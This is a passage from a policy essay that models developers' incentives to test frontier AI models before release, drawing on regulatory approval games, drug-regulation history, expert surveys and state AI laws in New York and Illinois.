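Parts of the New York and Illinois laws could strengthen this incentive. Developers must publish summaries of the risk assessments they carry out under their frameworks, so they have a reason to leave a potentially embarrassing test out of the framework. Both laws also excuse a misleading statement about risk if it was reasonable and made in good faith. A developer that never ran a test can more easily make a reassuring statement in good faith than one that ran it and saw the model fail. Redaction offers limited protection, since the developer must keep the unredacted information for five years.

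Greater liability for releasing a model untested would reverse the incentive. If courts treated an untested release as negligent, and the developer still bore only 90 after a clean result, the two-week test would be worth its cost once the developer's loss from releasing a dangerous model untested exceeded about 590. The developer would then be paying for legal protection as well as information, and might look for the cheapest test a court would accept.

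### Testing to persuade a regulator

The same problem arises when a regulator must decide whether to approve a product. *Research and the Approval Process* (Henry and Ottaviani, 2019) models approval as a game between a company and an evaluator. The company pays for research and gains from approval whether the product is good or bad. The evaluator gains if it approves a good product and loses if it approves a bad one. Results arrive continuously, and both sides see all of them.

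If the evaluator has to decide immediately, it approves whenever its expected payoff from approval is positive. With base-case payoffs, the model must have at least a 90 per cent chance of being safe. The company stops testing as soon as the evidence reaches that point, since more testing costs money and could only put approval at risk. If the evidence looks bad, it keeps testing until the chance of approval no longer justifies the expense.

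Suppose that the prior is 0.2 and research is almost free and instantaneous. Of 1,000 models, 800 are safe and 200 are dangerous. The company eventually wins approval for all the safe ones and for 89 of the dangerous ones, which makes the approved group exactly 90 per cent safe. The table compares this with the base-case test and a perfect one:

| Testing | Models approved per 1,000 | Dangerous models approved | Value to the regulator |
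|---|---|---|---|
| Company stops when approval is certain | 889 | 89 | 0 |
| Base-case test | 760 | 40 | 36 |
| Perfect test | 800 | 0 | 80 |

The regulator gains nothing from the company's research, because the gains on safe models exactly cancel the losses on dangerous ones. This is true even though the company has hidden nothing and every approved model had a 90 per cent chance of being safe, given the evidence. Henry and Ottaviani show that in this limiting case the company does as well by choosing when to stop its research as by designing the most persuasive test possible.

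A stricter evaluator gets better evidence before it approves anything. But the company then needs stronger evidence to win approval, so it abandons unpromising products sooner, including some good ones. Henry and Ottaviani find that the evaluator does better to commit in advance to a somewhat more lenient standard than it would otherwise set, which encourages the company to keep testing and leaves both sides better off.

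They link these arrangements to the history of American drug regulation. Early in the twentieth century, companies could largely choose when to start selling a drug. After a medicine containing a toxic solvent killed some 106 people, a 1938 law required companies to submit safety data. The regulator gradually gained the power to demand more, and in 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, the regulator gained authority to set standards for every stage of testing.

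AI developers in New York, Illinois and the EU don't need approval before release, but they still have audiences to persuade. The European Commission can ask for safeguards if its own evaluation raises "serious and substantiated concern", so a developer has a reason to publish evidence that makes such an evaluation seem unnecessary. The developer may also choose thresholds that its model is unlikely to cross. Ho and Berg criticised such a threshold in the uplift trial for Claude Opus 4, though that doesn't show that Anthropic chose it because the model was unlikely to cross it.

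### Should governments require testing?

The case for compulsory testing starts from the gap between 0 and 26.5, because a developer will skip tests that are worth their cost to society when other people bear most of the loss. A rule that applies to every developer can also reduce each developer's cost of delay, since a company that stops to test loses fewer customers if its rivals must stop too.

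*Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) surveyed 76 experts. Depending on the type of risk, 70 to 86 per cent agreed that risk assessments before release would be effective, and 62 to 87 per cent agreed that outside audits before release would be. At least 91 per cent considered every measure in the survey technically feasible. The measures may still not be worth their cost, even if they are effective and feasible.

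Delay is the main reason a testing duty might not be worthwhile for society. The base case assumes that society gains only what the developer gains from a safe release, but users usually gain as well. If users gained more than about $27 million on top of the developer's $100 million, and delay cost them a proportionate amount, the two-week test would no longer be worth running even for society. A uniform duty would also apply to models with priors so low that a flag wouldn't justify withholding them. New York and Illinois limit their main duties by revenue and training compute, which are rough guides to whether a particular model needs a test.

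Henry and Ottaviani give the objection more support. When research is free and delay costs nothing, an evaluator that commits to a standard achieves the best outcome for society. Once research or delay is costly enough, society can do better by letting the company apply when it chooses. A powerful evaluator ignores the company's costs and benefits, so it sets too high a standard and rejects too many good products. Loseto and colleagues also recommend lenient approval rules wherever governments use them. These results come from models in which both sides share a prior and see the same evidence, which is seldom true of a frontier AI developer and its regulator.

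The objection about delay is weaker against New York's law, because a developer can publish its report on release day without waiting for anyone. Illinois's audit requirement has been more controversial, and Freeman Mathis & Gary's *Illinois Legislature Passes Landmark AI Safety Bill* notes that some industry groups oppose it. But a yearly compliance audit needn't delay any particular release.

A more basic weakness is that a duty to test does little unless the developer must also act on the result. Suppose a government requires the developer that bears a loss of 90 to run the two-week test, but lets it decide what to do with the result. The developer releases the model either way, so society loses 22 in running costs and delay and gains no safety. If the developer must also withhold flagged models, society gains 7.3 after costs. The developer loses about 25, while other people avoid an expected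 loss of 32.4.

Guerreiro and colleagues propose a rule that combines the two duties. The regulator first decides whether a developer may release its product widely or must first test it on a limited group of users. It then uses the test results to allow a wider release or order a withdrawal. In their model, this achieves the best outcome for society even if the regulator can't tell what the developer believes about the risk. They cite Anthropic's restricted release of Claude Mythos Preview as an example of limited testing, although Anthropic decided when to widen access rather than a regulator.

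Their model leaves out fixed testing costs and treats the regulator's view of the risk as society's own. A regulator could misjudge the risk or lack the staff to assess the results before they go out of date. A duty to act could also be narrower than a ban. If the rule required flagged models to have the safeguards from the Opus 4 example, the developer could keep most of its gain on safe models, and society would still avoid most of the loss on the dangerous models the test caught.

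A duty to publish results can have some value even without a duty to act on them, because other people may act. A hospital might refuse to buy the model, a software company might hurry to fix its products, or the Commission might open its own evaluation. They can do so only if the published summary is detailed enough to change their decisions, and both state laws let developers redact details to protect trade secrets or security.
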